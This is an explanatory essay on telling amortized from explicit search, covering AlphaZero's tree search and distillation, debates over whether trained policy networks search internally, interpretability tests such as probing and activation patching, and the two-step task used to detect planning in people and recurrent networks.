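# Amortized and explicit search: telling a network that searches from one trained to imitate a search

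## How a search trains a policy network, and what it would mean for the network to search

A computer program can choose an action by explicit search or by amortized search. In explicit search, the program generates possible futures at the moment of decision, evaluates them and compares the results, as a chess engine does when it examines thousands of continuations before each move. In amortized search, a neural network first trains on the results of many searches, then maps a situation directly to an action without rerunning them. The term comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes a large cost by spreading it over the years in which the purchase is useful.

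Both occur in AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 and that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its planner, which carries out the explicit search, uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). MCTS builds a tree of possible futures through repeated simulations, favouring moves that look good or that it has seldom tried. AlphaZero's neural network has two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each available move, and the value output estimates how good the position is. People call these the policy network and the value network even when, as in AlphaZero, they share most of their layers. Training adjusts the policy output to reproduce the planner's results, which is called distillation.

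After training, the policy network can play without the planner. It then chooses each move in one forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers, and it still plays strongly. It is not obvious whether those layers apply many stored patterns and rules of thumb or carry out some search of their own. Any answer has to take the details of the training loop into account, because they determine what the network had a chance to learn.

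### The training loop

A Go board has 361 points and a full game can run to about 300 moves. The naive game tree comes to something like 361 to the power of 300, according to *Eric Jang*, a May 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the robotics researcher, who has rebuilt AlphaGo from scratch. No computer can enumerate a tree that large, so a planner has to choose well which small part of it to grow.

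*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the method used by the Go program AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applies it to chess and shogi with few changes. The network takes a position *s* and returns a list **p** of move probabilities and a number *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates the outcome. In the search tree, each node is a position and each branch is a legal move *a*. Each branch stores a visit count *N*, a mean value *Q*, and a prior probability *P* copied from the network's policy output **p**.

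A simulation begins at the root, which is the position on the board. In the *selection* stage the search walks down the tree, and at each position it takes the move that maximises

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits at s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

The *Q* term rewards moves that have done well so far. The other term, weighted by the constant *c*, rewards moves that have few visits and to which the network assigns a high probability. As a move collects visits, the denominator grows and this bonus shrinks, so early simulations follow the network's probabilities and later ones follow the measured values.

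The walk ends at a leaf, a position that is not yet part of the tree. *Expansion* adds its legal moves as new branches. *Evaluation* runs the network once on the leaf to get the priors for those branches and the estimate *v*. (Older versions of MCTS played the game out to the end with quick, often random moves at this stage, which AlphaGo Zero does not do.) *Backup* goes back up the path, adds one to each visit count and recomputes each *Q* as the mean of all evaluations passed up through that branch.

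Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and *c* is 1. After 16 simulations, the moves have 10, 5 and 1 visits and mean values of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.30. The square root of 16 is 4, so the bonuses are 2.4/11, 1.2/6 and 0.4/2, or about 0.22, 0.20 and 0.20. B has the highest total, 0.55, so the next simulation goes through B. If the leaf it reaches evaluates to −0.4, B's mean falls to 0.225 and its total to about 0.40. The following simulation then goes through C, whose total is now about 0.51, so one bad result below B is enough to redirect the search for a while.

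After 100 simulations, the visits might be 20 for A, 70 for B and 10 for C. If the mean values have stayed near 0.10, 0.35 and 0.30, the three totals are now all close to 0.39. The rule tends towards this balance because it keeps sending simulations to the option with the highest total. C has almost the same mean value as B but only a seventh of the visits, because the network gave it a low prior. Visit counts therefore reflect the network's priors as well as the results of the search.

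In self-play AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The planner then turned the visit counts at the root into a probability distribution **π**, with each probability proportional to *N* raised to the power 1/τ. At a "temperature" τ of 1 the example gives 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. At τ = 0.5 it gives roughly 0.07, 0.91 and 0.02, and as τ approaches zero all the probability goes to B. The program draws its move from **π**, plays the game to the end and records the result *z*, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with 0 for a draw in the games that allow one. Each position goes into the training data along with its **π** and its *z*, and gradient descent adjusts the weights θ to reduce

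l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The squared term pulls the value output towards the result of the game. The sum, a cross-entropy, pulls the policy output towards the visit distribution. The last term keeps the weights small (its *c* is unrelated to the one in the selection rule). The search then uses the updated network, and better priors and values improve the search, which in turn produces better targets.

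The loop works only if the search improves on the network that guides it. Silver and colleagues report that in AlphaGo Zero the search probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do. This is an empirical result and isn't guaranteed. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, which redesigns parts of AlphaZero, points out that some of AlphaZero's mechanisms perform poorly when there are few simulations. One is the random noise that training adds to the priors at the root so that neglected moves get tried. With few simulations, the noise can steer the search away from the network's good moves before the measured values can correct it.

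### One update, and what the target leaves out

The policy part of the loss is easy to follow by hand. The network's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target from the search is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is

0.2 × 0.511 + 0.7 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 1.18 nats,

a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. No network can bring this to zero, because the target is itself spread over three moves. The minimum is the entropy of the target, about 0.80 nats, and a network reaches it only by outputting exactly 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The remaining 0.37 or so measures how far the network is from the search.

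A network's last layer produces a raw score for each move, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. For this loss, the gradient with respect to each score is the network's probability minus the target probability, which gives +0.4 for A, −0.4 for B and 0 for C. A step of size 1 on the scores lowers A's by 0.4 and raises B's by 0.4. The probabilities become about 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11, so B is now the most probable move, and the loss drops to about 0.92. A real update changes weights that all positions share and averages over thousands of positions, so the scores for any one position won't change by exactly these amounts, but its gradient still pushes them in the same direction.

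The target consists of three numbers. It leaves out which positions the 100 simulations passed through, in what order, and whether any of them met a refutation that made the search abandon a line. Anthony, Tian and Barber, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), developed a similar loop for the board game Hex, with a tree search as "expert" and a network as "apprentice", and they mention as a practical convenience that a vector of well under a kilobyte can summarise each plan. The network would learn the same thing from two quite different searches that ended with the same visit counts, or from the same counts obtained without a search. The loss neither rewards the network for going through the planner's steps nor penalises it for doing so if some version of those steps turns out to predict the counts well.

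The training target can keep all or only part of the search's result. The simplest target is the move the search selected, which in the example means probabilities of 0, 1 and 0. The loss is then −log 0.3, about 1.20 nats, its minimum is zero, and the target no longer records that A got twice as many visits as C. Anthony and colleagues compared the two kinds of target on 100,000 Hex positions, each searched by their expert with 10,000 simulations. Both networks missed the search's top move at nearly the same rate, 47.0% with chosen-move targets and 47.7% with visit distributions. Yet the network trained on visit distributions was stronger by 50 ± 13 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 50-point lead predicts a score of about 57%. Their explanation is that visit distributions penalize an error less where the search gave the top moves similar numbers of visits, so training favors accuracy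 in positions where the choice matters.

This result is evidence against measuring imitation by agreement alone. Two networks can match the planner's choices equally often but differ in strength, because their mismatches occur on different decisions.

### Paying for a search before or after

Explicit and amortized search differ in what they optimize and when. Each time an explicit search receives a position *s*, it computes an action that maximises its estimate of value in *s*. An amortized search instead finds, during training, weights θ that minimise the average loss between the planner's answers and the network's over a collection of positions. Given a new position, the program then only evaluates the trained network, without further optimization. Discussions of AI alignment often call the two kinds of search direct optimization and amortized optimization.

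Amortization can require a great deal of computation during training. For each AlphaZero run, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's tensor processors to generate self-play games, mostly by running searches, and only 64, of a newer generation, to train the network on those games. Once trained, the network can choose a move with much less computation than a search. A search of 1,600 simulations calls the network up to 1,600 times, and each simulation depends on statistics from earlier ones. The raw network, that is, the policy network playing without the external search, runs once per move. In the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, a signal passes through 39 layers with adjustable weights and then 2 more in the policy output, with no loops back to earlier layers.

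The two also respond differently to extra computation. A planner with more time examines more of the tree and can select a move that no earlier search of that position selected. More training brings the network closer to the target distribution, including the planner's mistakes, and its behaviour in unfamiliar positions depends on how well it generalises. AlphaZero at full strength combines both methods, since its explicit search takes its priors and evaluations from an amortized one.

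Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, drew a related distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can produce candidates from a space of possibilities, get feedback on the quality of each, and output a single choice at the end. A control process gets only one path through the world, and each step counts. Demski's standard example is a heat-seeking missile. One process can contain the other. A chess program is a controller over the course of a game, since it cannot take moves back, and it runs a selection process before every move. Training also involves selection, because gradient descent tries out and adjusts weights over millions of positions. A distilled policy network is therefore a controller produced by a selection process, and it may or may not have another selection process inside.

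Demski quotes a standard from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier work on trained systems that themselves optimize. Under this standard, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically implements, not on its input-output behaviour. This is stricter than judging a controller only by its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very effectively because somebody optimized it, but it runs no optimization algorithm. A policy network could likewise play strong moves because it was optimized, without running an optimization algorithm itself.

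### Three hypotheses about a distilled network

Suppose a network has learned to reproduce a planner's move probabilities and plays well without the planner. One hypothesis is that it applies stored responses and heuristics. A heuristic here is a rule that maps features of the present position to an action without representing what the action leads to. Examples in chess are recapturing when the opponent has just taken a piece, and giving check when the enemy king has no pawns in front of it. A network can hold very many such rules, including rules about when other rules apply, and together they could produce excellent moves.

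Another hypothesis is that the network searches internally. Some layers would represent future positions or moves, and later layers would use these to choose the current move. The remaining hypothesis is that the network does both. It might use heuristics to narrow the choice to two or three moves and then calculate briefly to decide between them, or it might calculate in sharp positions and rely on patterns in quiet ones. The heuristics and the search could also conflict, so that the network calculates the right move but plays another.

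The theoretical case for expecting internal search starts from compression. A short program that searches for good openings can replace a long book of them, so a training process biased towards simple solutions might arrive at the search. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov answered that this argument conflates two meanings of "simple". Human programmers like short programs and usually have computing time to spare. A network trained by gradient descent, by contrast, may have an enormous number of weights but has a fixed number of steps per forward pass. Steps used to try out candidates can't be used to improve a direct policy. Vendrov therefore expects gradient descent to produce something closer to a thermostat than to a tree search, except on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

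The architecture gives more reasons to doubt that the network searches internally. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) discuss transformers, the type of network behind most language models and some recent chess networks. A transformer's layers do not share weights, so if a search needs to evaluate positions at five points, training has to build five evaluators in different layers, where an ordinary program would call one function five times. This makes an internal search harder to learn, especially one that relies on recursion.

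These are reasons to doubt that the network runs a miniature copy of MCTS, but they apply less to more efficient kinds of search. NicholasKees and janus note that people seldom enumerate candidates when they solve a hard problem. A strong chess player sees groups of pieces as units, and can rule out most moves without examining each one by starting from a constraint, such as a threat that every acceptable plan must meet. A network could do something similar in a few dozen layers. Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it had always been "very mysterious" to him how a ten-layer network can amortize such a deep simulation. The arguments from compression and fixed computation are about what training tends to favour, so they can't establish what a given network has learned.

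### Look-ahead is weaker than search

The description of internal search so far combines look-ahead and search, which need to be distinguished. Look-ahead means representing future moves or states and using them to choose the present move. To search, a network must also compare alternatives.

In some chess positions, White can sacrifice a knight, Black has to take it, and White's rook then gives mate. If a network given the position before the sacrifice represents the rook's final square, and this representation raises the probability of the knight move, then the network is looking ahead, because it uses a later move to choose the current one. But it may have represented only that line, which the arrangement of pieces brought up by association. To search, the network would also have to represent another continuation, such as a quiet knight retreat, estimate the value of each, and let the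 comparison affect its output.

The published evidence from chess mostly concerns look-ahead, the weaker property. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, begin by asking about "look-ahead or search" but report finding look-ahead in Leela's policy network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, adds evidence that the same network considers several possible move sequences, which is closer to search. It would amount to search if the choice among moves depended on how those sequences compare. Look-ahead need not imply search, because a network trained on a planner's results can benefit from recognising a winning line without comparing it with others. The planner has already made that comparison, and the visit counts reflect it.

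The comments under Vendrov's post show how much the question of whether a network searches depends on the definition of search. Vendrov defined search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and then returns the best, which he equated with Demski's selection. He treated it as a matter of degree, with more candidates making a process more search-like. Asked for an example of great skill without search, he named AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft. He was less sure about AlphaZero's policy network alone. He expected that it was not searching, but noted that it had learned to imitate the outcome of a search and might fail in similar ways. A commenter replied that, on the definitions they used, this network "definitely performs search", perhaps more clearly than any other current system.

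Within a few messages, the two suspected that they were using the word differently; they did not disagree about any experimental result. Vendrov clarified that he meant behaving as if iterating over solutions, especially away from the training data. His definition concerns behaviour, whereas the standard Demski quotes concerns internal structure, so a network could meet either one and fail the other. The thread also includes a broader definition, of the kind Vendrov attributes to John Wentworth, another writer on alignment. It treats search as general problem solving, meaning a procedure that takes any objective from a wide class and returns a plan that scores well on it. A chess policy network takes a position as input but no objective, so it would count under this definition only if some part of it could pursue other goals on request. The same network can therefore count as searching, not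 searching or undecided, depending on the definition.

If definitions differ this much, the boundary may be too unclear to be worth looking for. Most people would accept as search a procedure that generates random options and discards the bad ones, one that improves a single option by small steps, and binary search, which halves the space of options until one is left. These procedures differ in where they start, what they hold in memory and how they proceed. A definition wide enough for all three covers almost any computation that narrows things down in stages and gives an experimenter little idea of what to look for, while a narrow definition will miss whatever unfamiliar procedure gradient descent has put together. Besides, a network of fixed depth can only approximate an open-ended search with a finite series of operations, each of which might as well be called a heuristic.

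The objection is strong against the unqualified claim that a network searches, but much weaker against claims about component steps. An experimenter can check whether a network represents the position two moves ahead, whether its choice changes when that representation changes, and whether it also represents a rejected alternative. These checks don't require agreement on what "search" means.

### Why agreement with the planner cannot settle it

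The most natural test is to compare the network's moves with the planner's on many positions. High agreement shows that distillation worked, but not how the network produces its answers. A table listing the planner's move probabilities for every test position would agree with the planner perfectly, without any look-ahead, comparison or heuristic. So even perfect agreement on those positions can't prove that the network searches.

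A real policy network is not literally such a table. Each point of a Go board can be empty, black or white, which allows up to 3^361 arrangements, about 10^172. AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 1.4 billion samples, so after the opening, nearly every position in a new game is new to the network. Good moves in new positions rule out pure memorization, but they don't rule out heuristics, since a rule about exposed kings in chess, for example, also applies to new positions.

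More targeted behavioural tests can make some explanations less likely. An experimenter can choose positions in which two moves look alike and only a long forced sequence shows which is better, or change one distant detail that reverses the right answer. Success counts against simple heuristics, and failure beyond a certain sequence length suggests a limit on whatever calculation the network does. But for any finite set of tests, some richer set of heuristics would also pass. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply to the look-ahead findings in chess, contrasts internal algorithms with heuristics or memorized data. To decide between these, researchers also examine the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute during a forward pass.

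A *probe* is a small model trained to read information from the network's activations, such as the square to which a piece will move two turns later. If the probe does well on new positions, the information is present in some form. But the network may not use it, and the probe may be reading something correlated with it instead. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a king-safety probe that might actually track the number of pieces left on the board.

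*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in an internal activation. The experimenter runs the network on two positions, typically an original and a slightly altered copy with a different best move, and copies one activation from one run into the other. If the output changes, it depends on information in that activation. A common measure is the change in the log-odds of the correct move. For example, if patching lowers that move's probability from 0.8 to 0.5, its log-odds fall from about 1.39 to 0.

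*Ablation* means removing a component, for example by setting it to zero, and recording what the network can no longer do. Removing one part can disturb others unrelated to the question, so a loss of strength means little unless ablating comparable components in the same positions causes a smaller loss.

Patching and ablation give causal evidence that a probe cannot, but all three methods test a narrower hypothesis than the one the experimenter cares about. For example, a linear probe may find no trace of future moves in a network that represents them in another format. That result rules out only a linear representation of future moves, and the network may still be looking ahead.

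## Small decision trees and the two-step task

A tree with two successive choices is small enough to solve by hand, yet it can show how agents that make the same choice can differ. In one such tree, the agent first goes left to state A or right to state B. At A it can take a reward of 4 or 1, and at B it can take 3 or 2. The best plan is to go left and take the 4.

A planner finds this by working backwards. It takes the larger reward at each state, which makes A worth 4 and B worth 3, and then compares the two. A second agent stores only the response "left", which it learned from the planner's past answers. A third agent stores the outcome that each first choice used to lead to, which was the leaf with reward 4 for left and the leaf with reward 3 for right. It keeps the rewards in a separate list. To decide, it looks up the reward of each stored outcome and picks the higher, so it also goes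 left.

What this third agent stores is a simple successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, which credits the idea to Dayan, defines it as a table M of expected future visits. The entry for states *s* and *s′* is

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(s_t = s′) | s₀ = s ].

M(*s*, *s′*) is the expected number of visits to *s′*, discounted by delay, when the agent starts in *s* and behaves as usual. A visit *t* steps later counts for γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The value of *s* is the sum, over all states *s′*, of M(*s*, *s′*) times the reward at *s′*.

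*Reward Bases* derives the same table from the ordinary definition of value. If **r** lists the rewards and T contains the transition probabilities under the agent's current behaviour, the values are **r** + γT**r** + γ²T²**r** + …, or (I + γT + γ²T² + …)**r**. The sum in parentheses is M. An agent that has stored M can respond to a change in **r** with one multiplication. But a change in T alters every power of T, so the stored M is out of date.

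### Changing a reward, and changing where a choice leads

Suppose we change the 4 to 0 and give all three agents the new number. For the planner, A is now worth 1 and B is still worth 3, so it switches to right. The successor agent's stored outcomes are now worth 0 for left and 3 for right, so it switches too. The agent with the stored response still goes left.

The second change restores the 4 and swaps where the first choices lead, so that left leads to B and right leads to A. The planner goes right to reach the 4. The successor agent's table still lists the 4 under left, so the agent goes left and gets at most 3. Psychologists call the first change *reward revaluation* and the second *transition revaluation*.

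| Agent | Original tree | 4 cut to 0 | Left and right swapped | 2 raised to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | left | right | right | right |
| Stored response | left | left | left | left |
| Successor agent | left | right | left | left |

The last column shows a reward change that the successor agent fails to adapt to. In the past it always took the 3 at B, so the leaf that used to hold 2 has no weight in its table, and raising that reward to 6 doesn't change its choice. Even when the 4 fell to 0, it valued left at 0, although it could still have taken the 1. It passes a reward test only if the change doesn't require a new choice further down the tree. Researchers treat changes that do as a separate test, called *policy revaluation*.

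Experimenters have run such tests on people, and *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a typical design. Participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. Later they see each sequence only from the second stimulus on. For reward revaluation, the experimenter swaps the two rewards. For transition revaluation, the experimenter swaps the third stimuli and leaves each one with its old reward. Participants then choose between the two starting stimuli, which they have not seen since the change. Both changes make the better sequence the worse one, so the right choice reverses. A successor agent reverses its choice only when the rewards changed, because its entry for each starting stimulus still points to the old third stimulus.

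*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments by Momennejad and colleagues (2017) as showing that people, like the successor agent, have difficulty with changed transitions and changed policies. Momennejad and colleagues called this a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

A planner could show a similar weakness if it learned about transitions more slowly than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In the tree above, this planner would lower its estimate of the cut reward from 4 to 0.4 after one observation, and it would switch. After observing each swapped transition once, it would lower its estimated chance that left leads to A from 1 to 0.7, so it would keep going left. After a second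 observation of each, the chance would fall to 0.49 and it would switch. Slow adjustment to changed transitions is therefore weak evidence for a successor representation unless the experimenter knows that the participant has fully learned the new transitions.

### When the test is fair to a network

The same condition applies to a policy network. If its only input is a label for the start state, its input and output are the same before and after the change, whatever the layers compute. A planner with an outdated list of rewards would fail in the same way. A fair test needs an input that includes the reward at each leaf and, for the swap, a marker of where left and right lead.

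The changed tree must also be absent from the training data. If the network had trained on the tree with leaves 0, 1, 3 and 2 along with the planner's answer, it could pass by retrieving a stored response to that exact input. The experimenter should withhold certain combinations of rewards but still train the network on each reward at each leaf, because a network that has never received a 0 at some input might mishandle it for reasons unrelated to planning.

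Whether a network could memorise a table of the best first choices depends on the size of the tree. Suppose the reward at each leaf is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. A tree with four leaves has 5⁴ = 625 possible settings of the rewards, few enough for a table. A binary tree with five levels of choice has 32 leaves and 5³², or about 2.3 × 10²², settings. Training on 1.4 billion samples, as many as in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, would cover at most about one setting in 16 trillion. A network that chooses well on random settings of that tree therefore hasn't memorised them.

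The network could still be using a heuristic. One rule for the four-leaf tree is to add up the rewards on each side and go to the side with the larger sum, even though the agent will get only one of them. With a coin toss when the sums tie, this rule makes an optimal first choice in 585 of the 625 settings on average, or 94%. It can go wrong only in the 60 settings where one side is strictly better and the sums tie or favour the other side. The original tree is one of these, since 4 + 1 equals 3 + 2. On randomly drawn trees, the rule would be hard to tell from a planner, so the test should concentrate on those 60.

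### A network that takes maxima

A feed-forward network can also compute the exact answer. The usual building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. It gives the larger of two numbers through the identity

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

The sum *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*) equals the larger of *a* and *b*, because the ReLU outputs *a* − *b* when *a* is larger and 0 otherwise. In the original tree, A's value is 1 + ReLU(4 − 1) = 4 and B's is 2 + ReLU(3 − 2) = 3. The output layer subtracts B's value from A's and chooses left if the result is positive.

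Larger trees need more layers of the same kind. For the five-level tree, the first layer reduces 32 rewards to 16 maxima, and the following layers reduce these to 8, 4 and finally 2, which the output layer compares. The four layers compute 30 maxima, each using one unit for the difference and one to carry *b* forward, so 60 units replace a table of 2.3 × 10²² rows. If the input includes a marker for the swap, one more layer of four units can reverse the sign of the final difference when the marker is on, and the network then also passes the transition test. In a game with an opponent, some layers would take minima instead, using min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a).

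It is debatable whether this network searches. It evaluates every alternative and its choice depends on how they compare, which is more than look-ahead. It also performs the planner's calculation in the same order, and it meets Vendrov's definition of search. But explicit search also includes generating possible futures, and here the input supplies all of them. The network doesn't select which branch to examine next, and it can't handle a sixth level without another layer. I would call it an unrolled search, in which each step of the planner's loop has become a layer. Researchers have traced a planning circuit in a trained network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The weights here, however, come straight from the formula, and gradient descent might find a different solution.

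Patching distinguishes this network from a table even where their outputs agree. The experimenter first runs the network on the tree with the 4 cut to 0, where its internal value for A is 1. The experimenter then runs it on the original tree and copies in the two units whose sum is the value of A, so that this value is again 1. The output layer now compares 1 with 3 and chooses right, although the input still shows a reward of 4. If the experimenter copies in 3.5 instead, the network chooses left, as it does without patching, because the choice changes only when the value of A falls below that of B.

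A table in network form would have 625 units, one for each setting, with exactly one active at a time and passing on "left" or "right". No unit represents the value of A, so a patch can only copy the active unit, which determines the whole answer. The two networks therefore respond differently when the same patch from the tree with the cut reward is applied to a tree where A's leaves have rewards of 4 and 1 and both of B's leaves have rewards of 0. The maximum network compares 1 with 0 and still chooses left, while the table chooses right because the patch activates the unit for the tree with the cut reward.

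A probe could fail to detect this difference. A linear probe trained on all 625 settings can read the value of A from the table's units without error, even though the table never uses that value. Each setting has its own unit, so the probe can attach the right number to each.

### The two-step task

Psychologists and neuroscientists ask a similar question about people and animals, but they can't copy the value of A from one decision into another. They call an agent *model-based* if it evaluates its choices using a learned model of where they lead, and *model-free* if it simply becomes more likely to repeat choices that were rewarded. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the two-step task to distinguish the two by behaviour (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011).

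Seventeen people completed 201 trials each. On every trial they first chose between two options, which can stand for left and right in the tree. Left led to second-stage state A on 70% of trials and to state B on 30%, and right did the reverse. At A or B they chose again between two options, each with its own probability of paying money. The transition probabilities stayed fixed, but the four payoff probabilities drifted slowly and independently, so participants had to keep learning.

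Trials on which a rare transition ends in a reward distinguish model-free from model-based agents. Suppose an agent values A and B at 0.5 each, goes left, reaches B by the rare transition (probability 0.3) and is rewarded. With a learning rate of 0.5, a model-free agent raises its value for left from 0.5 to 0.75 and goes left again. A model-based agent raises the value of B to 0.75 instead. Left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. The model-based agent switches to right because it is more likely to lead back to B.

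A model-free agent repeats rewarded first choices more often than unrewarded ones, whichever transition occurred. For a model-based agent, a reward makes repeating the first choice more likely after a common transition and less likely after a rare one. This interaction between reward and transition is the behavioural signature of planning.

Daw and colleagues found both patterns. Reward made people more likely to repeat a first choice, and the interaction was also significant (p < 0.00005). The reward effect was positive in 14 of the 17 participants and the interaction in 10. When the researchers fitted a model that mixes the two kinds of value, the median weight was 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the model-based ones. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region that neuroscientists had associated with model-free learning, also reflected both kinds of value.

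### Habits with the same signature

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) uses simulations to show that some agents without a model also produce the interaction taken as evidence for planning in this task, so the interaction alone does not establish that an agent is planning.

Akam and colleagues began by showing that planning brings little benefit in the original task. Their simulated model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and their model-free agent on 55.8%, against 50% for random choices. Animals are unlikely to use a demanding strategy for no extra reward, so researchers who adapt the task for them tend to make the contrasts in transition and reward probabilities larger. In the simplified version that Akam and colleagues studied, common transitions occur 80% of the time and each second-stage state offers a single option. One state is rewarded with probability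 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the model-based agent won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

In the simplified version, even an ordinary model-free agent shows the interaction between reward and transition, although its learning rule doesn't use the transition. When the agent already strongly prefers its choice, that choice is usually correct, and correct choices produce more rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones. Sorting trials by reward and transition therefore also sorts them by how strong the preference was beforehand, and the agent tends to repeat choices it strongly prefers. Adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices removes the spurious effect. In the original task, the effect is so small that Akam and colleagues don't think it undermines the published human results.

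Two more sophisticated habits are harder to rule out. The *reward-as-cue* agent treats the end of one trial as a signal for the next. It goes left after a reward at A or no reward at B, and right after a reward at B or no reward at A. Model-free learning can acquire these four fixed responses. Suppose this agent goes left, reaches B by a rare transition and is rewarded. Its rule sends it right on the next trial, as planning would, but it hasn't evaluated where either choice leads.

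The rule uses only the latest trial, which distinguishes it from a model-based agent, for which the influence of earlier trials fades gradually. That influence fades in much the same way for the *latent-state* agent, which estimates which second-stage state is currently the good one. If both states are equally likely to be good at first, one reward at A raises the probability that A is the good state to 0.8, and another raises it to about 0.94, ignoring the small chance that the states have swapped roles. The agent then applies a fixed rule, choosing left if A is probably good and right if B is. In the simplified task, its reward rate didn't differ significantly from the model-based agent's. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two agents by fitting both models to the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, and real data sets are usually much smaller.

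The latent-state agent is more than a simple habit because it infers something about the present, but it then applies a stored response. Akam and colleagues compare it to the successor representation, since both approximate the results of planning without simulating what will happen.

This objection is weaker against the original human results. Participants learned the structure of the task in advance and completed only about 200 trials, while an agent needs many changes in payoff to discover how the location of a reward predicts the best next choice. After much more practice, people still show the signature of planning while doing another demanding task, and Akam and colleagues suggest that by then a latent-state habit may have replaced planning. A neural network trained on thousands of episodes is closer to a heavily practised person or an overtrained laboratory animal than to a participant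 in the original experiment.

One remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, as in the tree test where left and right change places. After a reversal, a reward at A no longer means that left is the better choice. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task that does this to block the habits. A latent-state agent could still do well by tracking which state is rewarded and which way the transitions run, and storing a response for each of the four combinations. Akam and colleagues rely on this being much harder to learn. That is plausible for an animal, but four combinations would be fairly easy for a network with dozens of units and a long training run to learn.

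### A recurrent network trained without a planner

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network with 48 units on a version of the task with 80/20 transitions. A recurrent network feeds its activity at one step back in at the next, so it can carry information from earlier trials. At each step, the network received the current state, its last action and the last reward. A model-free algorithm adjusted its weights to increase reward. The network was not trained to imitate a planner's choices, so unlike AlphaZero's policy network, it is not a case of distillation.

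The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on further episodes, so it could adjust within an episode only through changes in its activity. Its choices showed the signature of model-based control in all eight training runs. The network behaved as if it used a model of the task, even though the learning procedure that trained it stores no such model. Wang and colleagues suggest that dopamine-driven, model-free learning in the brain may similarly shape a prefrontal network that then behaves in a model-based way.

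This result rules out the simplest explanation, that the network repeats whichever action was just rewarded. The researchers also examined the influence of the previous five trials and found a pattern similar to one seen in rats, which they take to exclude an alternative model-free mechanism. A gradual fading of this influence over trials does count against a reward-as-cue agent, but the latent-state agent shows the same fading in simulations by Akam and colleagues.

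The details of training make a latent-state habit quite likely. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) kept the transitions at 75/25 in every episode and varied only which second-stage state was the good one. Training therefore contained just two kinds of episode, each with its own best first choice, and the test added no others. A network can get almost everything right by identifying which kind it is in and giving the stored response. Wang and colleagues reported a "perfectly model-based profile" but added that other interpretations were possible, citing Akam and colleagues.

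Researchers have interpreted similar behaviour in other systems in different ways. *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition* presents a network whose choices in a two-stage task resemble those of people, and classifies it as a reward-as-cue agent. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gives the language model GPT-3 the task in written prompts and concludes that it relied on a "deliberate model-based approach". Because that conclusion is also based on choices, it needs the same check for whether habits could produce them.

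Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained their own recurrent networks of this type on the task and examined the networks' activity on each trial. The activity fell into groups according to the last second-stage state and whether that state had been rewarded. Within each group, it lay along a curve, and position on the curve roughly matched the probability of each action. Ji-An and Mattar then fitted several families of models to the networks' action probabilities. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model predicted probabilities that were consistent with the networks' own from trial to trial. With more training, the networks became more like the latent-state model.

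This short conference abstract describes the networks' activity but reports no patching experiment, so it can't show which parts of the activity cause the choices. It is still the most direct evidence on what these networks learn, and it favours a stored response to an inferred situation over planning. Ji-An and Mattar call the representation they found an "augmented" latent-state representation, which implies that the simple version didn't fully capture it.

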